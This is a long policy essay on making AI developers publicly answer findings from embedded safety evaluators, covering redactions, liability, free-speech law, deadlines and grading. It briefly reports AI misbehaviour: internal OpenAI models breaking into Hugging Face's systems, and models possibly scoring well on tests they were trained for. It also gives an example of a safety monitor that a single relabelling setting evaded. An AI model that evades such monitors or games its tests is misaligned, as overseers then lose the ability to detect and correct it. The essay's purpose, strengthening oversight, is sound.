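| Review of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Approve or reject it | Asked for one material edit |
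| Summaries of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, September and November 2026 | Edit METR's draft, which METR then signed off | Not stated |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October 2026 | Veto it or redact any part | Neither |
| Assessment of faster AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact anything non-public | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI asked METR for one small edit, which was to remove a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft. METR had included the comparison to show how the company responded to its request for clear danger thresholds, but OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change. However, readers lost evidence of what METR's finding had changed on the request that OpenAI answered least well.

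Anthropic had more power over the October review, including a veto, but used less of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, write that after Anthropic's feedback they made only minor changes to wording and method and kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto could affect a review if the reviewers avoid what they expect the company to block.

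The October review was also fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. METR saw far more of the company's data for the November assessment, but Anthropic also cut much more from the result. This may be a general problem with embedded evaluators, because the better their access, the more of their evidence a developer will want to keep private.

Findings can also go out of date before they appear. METR (2026) based its summary of Mythos 5.1 partly on ten business days of access to the model. Its summary of Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) came out with the model on 9 November but contained observations from 23 September. METR referred readers to the newer assessment for a fuller picture.

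### Danger, competition and embarrassment

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive.

The first reason, danger, is the easiest to manage. As with SEC letters, the developer can remove the dangerous detail and publish the rest once it has fixed the weakness. Danger can therefore often justify delaying the answer, but seldom withholding it permanently.

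Commercial secrets last longer and are harder to separate from the answer. For example, a developer that refused to delay a training run because of how much computing power it had already reserved could not explain this properly without revealing its plans. Anthropic also had a safety argument for its November redactions, since evidence about how AI speeds up research might help other developers speed up theirs. The argument is serious, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would also make it.

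The House of Commons business committee's first letter to Anthropic asked for the full METR report or an explanation of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), gave one reason for all the redactions. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of the public version, but said Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

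Confidential disclosure of this kind would let someone other than METR check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The committee would have to protect the material and find people who can understand it. METR has suggested similar tiers, in which a developer shares its most sensitive information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*.

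Embarrassment is a bad reason to withhold an answer, but a developer can easily claim one of the other reasons instead. For example, Anthropic's public risk report in August did not reveal how close its private estimate of the research speed-up was to two. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic later let METR publish the private estimate, so it was probably not much of a trade secret. The company may have wanted to avoid an awkward headline, or just been reluctant to publish a rough figure.

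One way to tell whether a developer withheld information out of embarrassment rather than for another reason is to ask whether it would have withheld the same kind of information if it had been flattering. A company that publishes its monitor's detection rate when the rate is 98% can't easily claim that a rate of 60% is a trade secret. An evaluator that has read the full text can apply this test. METR made a similar check in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), reading the report with and without redactions and judging that the redactions were justified on balance.

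A developer can avoid this check by omitting evidence instead of redacting it. Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarized. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave out the rest. A rule that covered only redactions would encourage developers to write less detailed answers.

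### What a redaction statement tells readers

METR now tries to tell readers how much the redacted material matters. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, opens by stating that, except where the report notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

The cuts did matter in the November assessment. Anthropic could remove evidence, but it could not stop METR from disclosing the removal or saying whether the findings depended on the missing evidence. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

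Readers of that assessment know that its conclusion rests on evidence they can't see, which is much better than not knowing. But they still have to trust METR's judgement, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to interpret it as a whole. Other experts might well read such evidence differently, so redacting it does more harm than redacting evidence that points clearly one way.

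*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes a broader version of this argument. An auditor can verify a claim if there is a settled method for checking it, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might undermine human control. Even good scores on tests of a model's behaviour are hard to interpret, because the developer may have trained the model to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks that relying on an evaluator's private judgement would keep the field from developing safety standards. She was giving her personal views, but she works at METR, one of the evaluators whose judgement the public would have to rely on.

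The statement also depends on METR's willingness to argue with developers. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions in the Frontier Risk Report and sometimes refrained from making unflattering claims. It also offered the companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without public notice. METR explains that its work relies on strong working relationships with the companies. However, it showed them a draft a week before publication as notice and did not ask for their approval.

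Even a short list of what has been left out can help. When a reader asked about redactions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato replied in a comment that they covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. A developer could attach a similar list to its answer without revealing anything sensitive.

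### How an answer can be used in a lawsuit

Suppose an evaluator finds that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in long conversations. The developer publicly accepts the finding and promises to fix it by March. In February, someone follows the chatbot's advice and is badly hurt. American courts generally allow a company's own statements as evidence against it, so the injured person's lawyer could show the jury that the developer knew about the problem and agreed it was real. Proof that a company knew about a danger can also increase the damages it owes.

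Charnock and colleagues recognize that developers may fear legal trouble from what embedded evaluators uncover. They suggest agreeing in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive material and respond if a court demands documents.

However, much of this legal risk comes from the finding rather than the answer. Once an evaluator has sent a written warning, the developer will struggle to deny that it knew, and a court can usually order it to hand over the warning and its internal discussions. Publication makes this evidence easier to find before anyone sues. Accepting the finding adds to the risk because it makes it harder for the developer to argue that the evaluator was wrong.

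American securities law also lets investors sue a listed developer over misleading statements about important facts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company had not told investors how a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel might hurt its storage business. The Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the main rule against misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Other rules require companies to disclose certain facts, but a developer that is free to say nothing about a finding will often be safer staying silent than explaining only part of it.

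Vague statements also carry less legal risk. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had made general claims about its commitment to following the rules and then run into trouble with regulators. A federal appeals court rejected the case because the claims were too generic for investors to rely on. By the same logic, "we take monitoring seriously" is harder to sue over than "our monitor now catches 95% of these attacks". Developers therefore have a legal incentive to give the boilerplate answers that a duty to answer is meant to prevent.

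The earlier model of the developer's choice assumed that punishment would cost the developer $10 million. On that assumption, if a specific refusal carries $300,000 more in expected legal costs than a vague one, the developer will prefer the vague refusal unless it raises the chance of punishment by more than 3 percentage points. An evaluator that publicly graded vague answers as inadequate might raise the chance by that much, but readers who only skim the answers would not.

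Since 1995, American law has given listed companies a defence against investors' claims over plans and forecasts that turn out wrong, as long as the companies gave meaningful warnings about what might change. A listed developer could use it for a statement such as "we plan to finish the repair by March, but testing may delay it". The defence does not cover statements about present facts or statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not have relied on it for the prospectus it published before its November listing.

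### Protections that other fields have tried

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on whether admitting mistakes leads to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's health system began admitting its medical errors to patients and offering compensation. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.8. Claims also fell elsewhere in Michigan during part of that time, so the programme may not explain the whole drop. But the results count against the fear that admitting mistakes must greatly increase lawsuits.

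Legal protection without compensation has worked less well. Many American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, found that these laws did not generally reduce doctors' legal risk, and that doctors who don't perform surgery became more likely to be sued. Patients may learn from an apology about a mistake they would not otherwise have noticed, and can then look for other evidence. People could likewise learn about a fault from an AI developer's published answer, even if no court would admit the answer itself.

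Aviation separates learning about accidents from deciding who pays for them. A federal law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, although they can use the facts its investigators gather. Pilots who report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty if the violation was unintentional and they report it within ten days. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests people will describe their mistakes when it is safe. But NASA removes the pilots' names before sharing the reports, whereas a public answer from one of a handful of AI developers could not be anonymous.

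The closest precedent may be the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which Congress passed in 1998, when companies were reluctant to discuss whether their computers would fail at the start of 2000. The Act generally prevented people from using a company's statements about its readiness to prove a case against it, unless the company had acted in bad faith. It is unclear how much more openly companies spoke as a result, because the approaching deadline put pressure on them anyway.

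A similar law for AI could keep a developer's answer out of some lawsuits while still letting people harmed by a model use the evaluator's finding and the company's internal records. It should not protect lies, because readers would have no reason to believe the answers if it did. It would also be hard to extend to claims by investors, who need to rely on what a listed company tells them.

### What the First Amendment allows

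American courts are most tolerant of compelled speech when a company has to state plain facts about what it sells. The test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this because the information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome.

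Courts apply stricter tests to requirements that don't qualify for this one. For other kinds of commercial speech, the government usually has to show that the rule directly serves an important interest and goes no further than necessary. Outside commercial speech, a law that requires someone to talk about a particular subject generally has to be the narrowest way to serve a compelling interest, and few laws meet that standard.

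The conflict-minerals case shows that a court can strike down part of a duty to disclose facts because of the wording it requires. A 2010 law told companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had helped finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some had to state publicly that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014 and again in 2015), a federal appeals court ruled that this statement violated the First Amendment because it made companies accept moral blame for a war. The court also held that the *Zauderer* test covered only advertising and product labels. It left most of the duty to investigate and report in place.

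A duty to answer might violate free-speech law even though developers would choose their own words. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), X challenged a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X could have written whatever it liked, including that it did not define those terms. The appeals court still ruled that these reporting requirements were probably unconstitutional. It did not regard the reports as commercial speech, and it objected that they forced companies to take a public position on controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce the requirements. Most leading American AI developers have their headquarters in the same court's jurisdiction.

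The two rulings suggest that some parts of a duty to answer are safer than others.

| What the developer must publish | How a court might see it |
|---|---|
| The result of a test, or the date of a repair | A fact about its product, and the easiest to defend |
| Whether it will carry out a recommendation | A fact about its plans, and probably defensible |
| Why it refuses | Partly fact and partly opinion, so uncertain |
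| Whether its model is an unacceptable danger to society | An opinion on a disputed subject, and the hardest to defend |

The problem in the third row is serious because the reasons are the main point of comply or explain. A legislature could reduce the risk by asking for the facts behind a refusal, such as what the developer tested and what the repair would cost. A state could also argue that whether a monitor misses some kinds of activity is a technical question, unlike what counts as hate speech. That argument is good for narrow findings but much weaker for a finding that a model might escape human control, which experts dispute.

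AI developers have started to challenge disclosure laws in court. In December 2025, xAI sued California over a law that makes developers publish summaries of the data they use to train their models. It argued that the law took its trade secrets and forced it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Also in December 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to list state AI laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A state that required developers to answer safety findings should expect a challenge. The First Amendment doesn't limit the EU, whose platform rules already require companies to give reasons for refusing their auditors' recommendations.

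### Why the Nasdaq rule failed

The best-known American defeat for comply or explain came in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. SEC* (2024), when nine of seventeen appeals judges struck down a Nasdaq rule on grounds other than free speech. The rule, which the SEC had approved in 2021, asked most listed companies to have at least two diverse directors, including a woman and someone from a racial minority or the LGBTQ+ community, or to explain why they did not.

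The challengers had raised constitutional objections, but the court decided the case on narrower grounds. It held that the SEC could approve only rules related to the purposes of the 1934 law that gives it power over stock exchanges, such as preventing fraud and manipulation. The majority did not think information about directors' race, sex and sexuality served those purposes.

The ruling therefore does not stop Congress or a state legislature from creating a comply-or-explain duty, but it makes it riskier for a federal agency to create one under an old law written for another purpose. The SEC could probably ask a listed AI developer about safety findings that matter to its investors, but it would have trouble justifying a general comply-or-explain duty meant to protect the public from dangerous models. The decision would not bind New York's financial regulator, which is governed by state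 law and may be able to add reporting requirements under the RAISE Act. Its authority to require replies to evaluators would still be stronger if the legislature mentioned them explicitly.

### Voluntary and guaranteed access

A duty to answer publicly could survive in court and still fail, because developers could stop inviting evaluators. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. There is no sign that Anthropic was trying to avoid criticism, but the case shows that a developer can refuse an expert government body.

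The cost of a duty would also grow with the number of findings. Suppose a developer values an evaluator's work at $2 million a year, and each public answer costs it $250,000 more than a private one. It would gain from inviting an evaluator that makes seven findings a year, but lose from inviting one that makes nine. Developers would therefore stop inviting the most thorough evaluators first. According to PulseAugur, METR has acknowledged that disclosure rules may also discourage developers from looking for risks at all.

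So far, public criticism has not had this effect on Anthropic. METR published several unflattering conclusions about Anthropic's risk reports in early 2026, and in October the company gave METR employee-like access. It also took on two more evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. But Anthropic had just promised such access and signed the White House Accord, so backing out would have been awkward. It also kept control over what METR could reveal, and a public duty would weaken that control. Less cooperative developers might react differently.

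Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole arrangement of voluntary access because METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Gyges also points to METR's small staff and to its social ties with people at AI companies, which METR discloses. On this view, protecting voluntary access is a poor reason to avoid a duty to answer, because that access was never a real check. This goes too far, since METR's visits have found weaknesses that Anthropic then fixed. But Gyges is right that an evaluator whose access can be withdrawn has to choose its arguments carefully.

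Guaranteed access would remove the easiest way for a developer to avoid answering findings, which is to keep outside evaluators out. Charnock and colleagues note that American law already provides for onsite inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers. A meat company that dislikes an inspector's findings cannot refuse to be inspected. In Illinois, where audits will be compulsory from 2028, a duty to answer the auditor could not reduce the number of audits, although developers might look harder for a lenient auditor.

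A law can more easily get an evaluator into a company's offices than make its staff speak openly. METR learned much about Anthropic by interviewing its staff, who had little reason to be guarded. If the company had to answer every finding in public, its lawyers might want to sit in on those interviews, and engineers might stop volunteering problems. Inspectors in other industries partly make up for guarded interviews by demanding records and testing equipment themselves. AI evaluators could do the same if the law gave them access to the models and logs as well as the staff.

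## How a duty could be written, and what the alternatives are

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest proposal for a duty to answer, though it takes up only a few sentences. They ask developers to publish plans, reasons and progress reports, and suggest that evaluators could recommend a time limit for each repair and then assess whether the developer had made the repair. As the system matured, serious concerns that the developer's board had failed to address would go to a government body in a largely unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues do not examine how serious a concern must be to be reported this way.

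Current agreements require less of developers. In November 2026 OpenAI took on Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The terms include no promise that OpenAI will respond to Transluce's findings. The two organisations have not settled the details of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027, so they could still add such a promise.

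### Which findings need an answer

The duty could begin only when an evaluator sends a formal, numbered finding that identifies the model or safeguard, gives the evidence and rates the danger. A duty that covered every remark by an outsider would discourage useful conversations. For example, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers so that they can make improvements (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). If OpenAI had to reply publicly to every bug Goodfire mentioned, the two would probably talk less.

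The evaluator should mark the key findings before it sees any reply. The developer would answer those in full, but would need to give only a decision and one sentence of explanation for each of the others. This would resolve the inconsistency in Charnock and colleagues' paper over whether developers must explain every refusal or only the important ones.

Safety institutes and evaluators with formal access are the obvious bodies to issue findings. A law could require the evaluators to meet a published standard of independence, which would include controlling their own reports and accepting no payment that depends on the result. Even without such a law, Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

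The duty is harder to extend to findings from uninvited critics. One solution is to let anyone submit a finding to a safety institute, which could adopt it and so start the developer's deadline to respond. The institute would need staff to sort good submissions from bad ones, and it might quietly drop findings that are awkward for a developer to keep that developer's cooperation. Publishing a list of the findings it declined to adopt would make that harder.

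### Deadlines when models change every few weeks

AI developers would need a shorter deadline than the 60 days Meta has to answer its Oversight Board. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks of Mythos 5.1. At that pace, a developer with 60 days to answer a finding it received two weeks after one release could wait until the next model was out.

A duty could require a developer to answer a finding within 30 days, or before it releases another model that might have the same weakness, whichever comes first. If a finding arrived on 1 March and such a model was due on 20 March, the developer would have to answer by 20 March. It could answer "undecided" if it gave a date for the decision and described what would limit the danger until then. An evaluator could disrupt a launch by sending a finding the night before, so the earlier deadline might apply only if the finding arrives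 at least a week before the release or concerns an urgent danger.

A model may also change before the developer answers. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. This makes sense for reassuring findings, because a clean result from March may no longer hold by June. For a critical finding, the same rule would let a developer avoid answering by making a small change to the model. Critical findings should stay open until the developer or the evaluator shows that the change removed the weakness.

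### What an answer has to contain

| Field | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Accept, accept in part, refuse or undecided, separately for the finding and the recommendation |
| Reason | A response to the evaluator's evidence, with any new evidence |
| Owner | A named senior employee who can order the work |
| Date | When the work will be finished, or when the company will decide |
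| Interim safeguard | What limits the danger until then, or a statement that nothing does |

Charnock and colleagues warn that a safety lead may lack the authority to make a company do something expensive. The owner should therefore be someone who controls the engineers and the budget, even if the safety lead writes the answer.

The interim safeguard matters because a proper repair can take months. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that the company's monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitor missed all of it. A developer that needed time to redesign the labelling could monitor all traffic in the meantime and accept more false alarms. If a developer admits that it has no interim safeguard, customers can decide whether to limit their own use of the model.

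Apollo's agreement with OpenAI includes an attestation rule that could make these answers more reliable. Apollo, quoted by Mowshowitz, says it can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Whoever is responsible for a company's answer could likewise attest to its factual statements. If the company attested that it had fixed a problem and the evaluator later found nothing had changed, the company would find it harder to blame a misunderstanding.

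### A confidential annex

Some answers need a public part and a confidential annex. Transluce will give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee its complete, unredacted findings, so the committee can compare them with the public version. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so a government safety institute should probably receive the annex too for key findings.

The public part should list what the annex contains, much as METR's November assessment of Anthropic listed the evidence METR could not discuss. For each item, a developer could give the type of material, the reason for withholding it and whether the developer's decision depends on it. An entry such as "Results of two tests, withheld because they describe a working attack, essential to our refusal" reveals very little to an attacker but lets readers judge how much to trust the rest.

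Unreleased models leave a bigger gap. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement forbids Transluce from publishing results about such models. A duty that covered only published findings would therefore miss these results, even though the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were internal. The developer could answer such findings entirely in the annex and publish only their number, their severity and how many remained open.

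### Who grades the answer, and what happens if it is bad

The evaluator that made the finding is best placed to notice an evasive answer, but it has a reason to defend its own work. It could grade the answer first, and a second evaluator could decide disputes. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees American audit firms. The body could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such a body could also sample an evaluator's grades and check whether they were too generous to developers that had invited the evaluator back.

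Cotra's objection that nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI also applies to grading. A grader can partly avoid the problem by judging the developer's reasons without estimating the size of the risk. METR did this when it found that the evidence in an Anthropic report did not adequately support the report's conclusion, even though METR agreed with that conclusion.

Grades can be very detailed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each part of a company's safety policy as a percentage and weights the parts. It gave Anthropic's policy 90% for its commitments to share test results and 50% on having third parties replicate them, and quoted the passages behind each score. The quotations are useful because readers can judge the score for themselves and disagree with it. But the percentages suggest a precision that no grader has, and a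 short scale with written reasons would be enough.

A developer whose answer got a bad grade could have two weeks to improve it. After a second bad grade on a key finding, the matter would go to the board, and the third step would be to send the finding and the annex to a government body with the power to investigate. Reserving fines for missing answers and false statements would be safer. If a regulator could fine a developer for weak reasons, the evaluator's opinion would be close to an order, and American courts might object to penalties for unpopular opinions.

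Governments could add pressure as customers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, and a government could similarly refuse to buy a model while a badly graded answer from its developer remained unresolved. That would matter more to a company with large government contracts than to one that sells mostly to consumers.

### Two standards for judging reasons

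The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) grades national authorities' answers under its act-or-explain procedure. Assessors grade the parts of each recommendation separately and combine the results. An authority with a good reason for doing nothing can get the positive grade "inaction sufficiently explained". For example, a country where hardly anyone borrows in foreign currency could reasonably ignore advice to restrict such loans. If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the Council of the EU, in which national governments sit. When the recommendation is public, the European Parliament can invite the ESRB's chair to present the decision.

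English law offers a test for whether the reasons for rejecting a finding are good enough. The Parliamentary Ombudsman investigates complaints about government departments, but her findings do not bind ministers. In 2006 she found that official information about the security of company pensions had been inaccurate and incomplete, and the government rejected the finding. In *R (Bradley) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2008), the Court of Appeal ruled that a minister needed cogent reasons to reject the ombudsman's finding, and that having a reasonable view of his own was not enough. It held that the minister's rejection of this finding was irrational.

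Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitor misses 30% of staged attacks, while the developer's own test shows that it misses 5%. If the developer only had to hold a reasonable view, citing its own test would be enough. Under the *Bradley* standard, it would have to explain what was wrong with the evaluator's test, perhaps that the attacks used permissions no real agent has.

The ombudsman has a mandate from Parliament and can compel witnesses and documents. An evaluator who spent three weeks with limited access deserves less deference, so the reasons needed to reject a finding should depend on how thorough the investigation was. *Bradley* also gives ministers more freedom to refuse a remedy the ombudsman recommends than to reject her findings. A duty on AI developers could keep this distinction by using the *Bradley* test for rejected findings and the ESRB's grades for refused recommendations.

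### One finding from start to finish

One of METR's recommendations to OpenAI shows how the duty described here would work. METR found that readers of the gpt-oss model card cannot tell what result would make OpenAI class a model as "High", and recommended that OpenAI publish and justify its criteria. Because METR marked this recommendation as highly urgent, OpenAI would owe a full answer within 30 days, or before releasing the models if that came first. OpenAI should have been able to meet that deadline, since it later told METR that it already had thresholds for biological and chemical risk.

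Both answers below are invented illustrations, and OpenAI wrote neither of them. The first is weak.

> We value METR's feedback and are committed to transparency. Our capability decisions draw on many kinds of evidence, and fixed criteria would not capture the complexity of this work. We will continue to explore ways to share more about our approach.

The second also refuses to publish the criteria, but adequately.

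> We accept the finding that readers cannot tell from our model card what result would make a model High. We decline to publish exact scores for biological risk, because they would show which laboratory skills we think attackers still lack. The annex gives two examples. Our refusal means the public cannot check whether we moved a threshold after seeing a result. We will therefore give METR and a government safety institute our thresholds, with our reasons, ten days before any test that uses them. We will also publish a digital fingerprint of the document. Until this begins on 1 October, we will treat any model that beats our expert score on ProtocolQA as High. Our head of research is responsible.

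A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. If OpenAI changed one number in the file, the code would no longer match, so METR could tell whether the thresholds had changed. OpenAI would have to add a long random string to the file before calculating the code, or someone could discover the thresholds by trying likely scores until one produced the published code.

| | Weak refusal | Adequate refusal |
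|---|---|---|
| Is the decision clear? | No, it never actually refuses | Yes |
| Does it deal with the finding? | No | Yes, it accepts it |
| Would the reason fit any developer? | Yes | No, if the annex supports it |
| Does it admit the remaining risk? | No | Yes |
| Owner, date and interim safeguard | None | All three |
| Illustrative ESRB grade | Inaction insufficiently explained | Inaction sufficiently explained |
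| Illustrative *Bradley* result | Fails | Nothing to test, because it accepts the finding |

The second answer adopts a compromise that METR suggested. METR would prefer developers to publish fixed thresholds, but it recognised that this is difficult when they add new tests. It suggested, as a practical alternative, sharing updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before any test that uses them. METR would therefore have trouble calling the second refusal unreasonable, though it might still question the examples in the annex. If the examples showed only that OpenAI preferred privacy, the grade should fall.

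OpenAI's first real answer, which described a "holistic process", was close to the weak illustration. It was consistent with OpenAI's published framework, in which the company says it relies partly on overall judgement. But the framework was part of what METR found unclear, so citing it does not answer the finding. OpenAI's second answer did not explain why its thresholds had to stay private, so the refusal to share them would probably count as insufficiently explained on the ESRB's scale.

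After 1 October, METR would check that it had received the thresholds on time and that the fingerprint matched. It would close the recommendation only after OpenAI had completed at least one round of tests this way.

### Stronger and weaker tools

| Tool | Who decides | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | The developer | Cheap repairs and unsettled questions | The developer can refuse costly repairs |
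| Binding order | A regulator | Clear, serious dangers | A mistaken order is expensive |
| Release condition | A regulator or evaluator | Dangers that begin with release | It misses models used only internally |
| Mandatory audit | The auditor decides what to report | Checking whether companies keep their promises | A finding need not lead to a repair |
| Liability | A court, after the harm | Harm to people who can prove the cause | Damages may exceed what the company can pay |

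Binding orders can change decisions that a duty to answer would not. In the earlier example, delaying the release would cost the developer $20 million and punishment would cost it at most $10 million, so it would not delay. An order backed by a $600 million fine, the EU maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue, would make delay cheaper if the chance of the fine exceeded about 3.3% (20 ÷ 600). But if the evaluator's test was faulty, the order would cost the developer $20 million with no benefit to the public.

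Release conditions put pressure on a developer when delay is most expensive. The United States has only a voluntary version. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a prerelease review for the most capable models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. If a developer earns $1 million a day from a new model, a compulsory 20-day review costs it $20 million even if the reviewers find nothing. That cost may be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not for every minor update.

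Mandatory audits guarantee that somebody examines the developer, which a duty to answer cannot do. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier AI. The second uses more private information and relies less on the company's own statements, and they want the leading developers to reach it soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The two duties therefore complement each other.

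Liability doesn't require an evaluator, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has its own reason to look for dangers. But it works poorly for rare disasters that would cost more than the developer is worth. Suppose a release has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, which would justify a delay costing $20 million. But a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $10 million and it goes ahead with the release. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require the developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks. However, insurers might refuse to cover the largest disasters.

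These tools can also work in sequence. A regulator could be allowed to issue an order only after a developer had given two inadequate answers to the same key finding. The developer would get a fair chance to show that the evaluator was wrong, and the regulator would start with a written record of the dispute. This process would be too slow for an imminent danger, so the regulator would need a way to skip it.

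### Objections from both sides

People who think a duty to answer is too weak can point to how quickly OpenAI narrowed a public promise. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that the company would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Nine weeks later it announced a programme that looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. If a developer can narrow such a public promise, it could also narrow the promises in a long list of technical answers.

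Their deeper objection is that the company that profits from a release still decides whether it is safe enough. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, welcomed reports in May 2026 that the White House might oversee testing before release. He called this a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate", in a statement published by Hardin (2026) in *White House working group on AI*. His argument also applies to a duty to answer, though he was not discussing one. A public record of polite refusals could delay stronger laws if politicians took it as a sign that somebody was dealing with the problem.

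Others would find the duty burdensome. Suppose four evaluators each send a developer ten key recommendations a quarter, or 160 a year, and the developer refuses half. Answering them would cost $8.8 million a year, at the earlier figures of $100,000 for a defensible refusal and $10,000 for an acceptance. That is a small sum for OpenAI. But if each refusal takes two weeks of an expert's time, the refusals alone would occupy more than three experts full-time, who could probably be fixing problems instead.

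Smaller developers would feel the cost more. Desai warns that assessments too expensive for smaller firms will leave gaps across the market. Illinois spares smaller firms the expense by applying its audit rule only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and a duty to answer could use the same limit. That would exempt a small company with a dangerous model, so a safety institute might need the power to bring individual models under the duty.

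A comply-or-explain duty may also push a developer that fears a public dispute to carry out a recommendation it knows is mistaken, especially if complying takes less work than writing a good refusal. Limiting full answers to key findings would reduce the workload, but only a grader willing to approve good refusals would ease the pressure to follow bad advice.

A third group would start with a modest duty and strengthen it later. Charnock and colleagues call their recommendations a starting point and expect escalation to government to be difficult while access remains voluntary. A developer might sign a contract this winter that requires it to explain itself, but refuse to give an evaluator a veto. Two years of graded answers would then show legislators which recommendations developers carry out willingly and which they refuse without good reasons. Those who want binding rules can fairly reply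 that first steps often become permanent. Setting a date to review the duty and publishing the answers in a form that researchers can count would make that less likely.

Federal policy has also been unstable. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025 and created the voluntary review 17 months later. A commitment in a developer's contracts and safety framework would not depend on who is president, although the developer could later withdraw it.

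The signatories of the White House Accord could make such a commitment early. Stan reports that each has agreed to announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. A company could include in that roadmap a promise to answer its new auditor's key findings publicly within 30 days.
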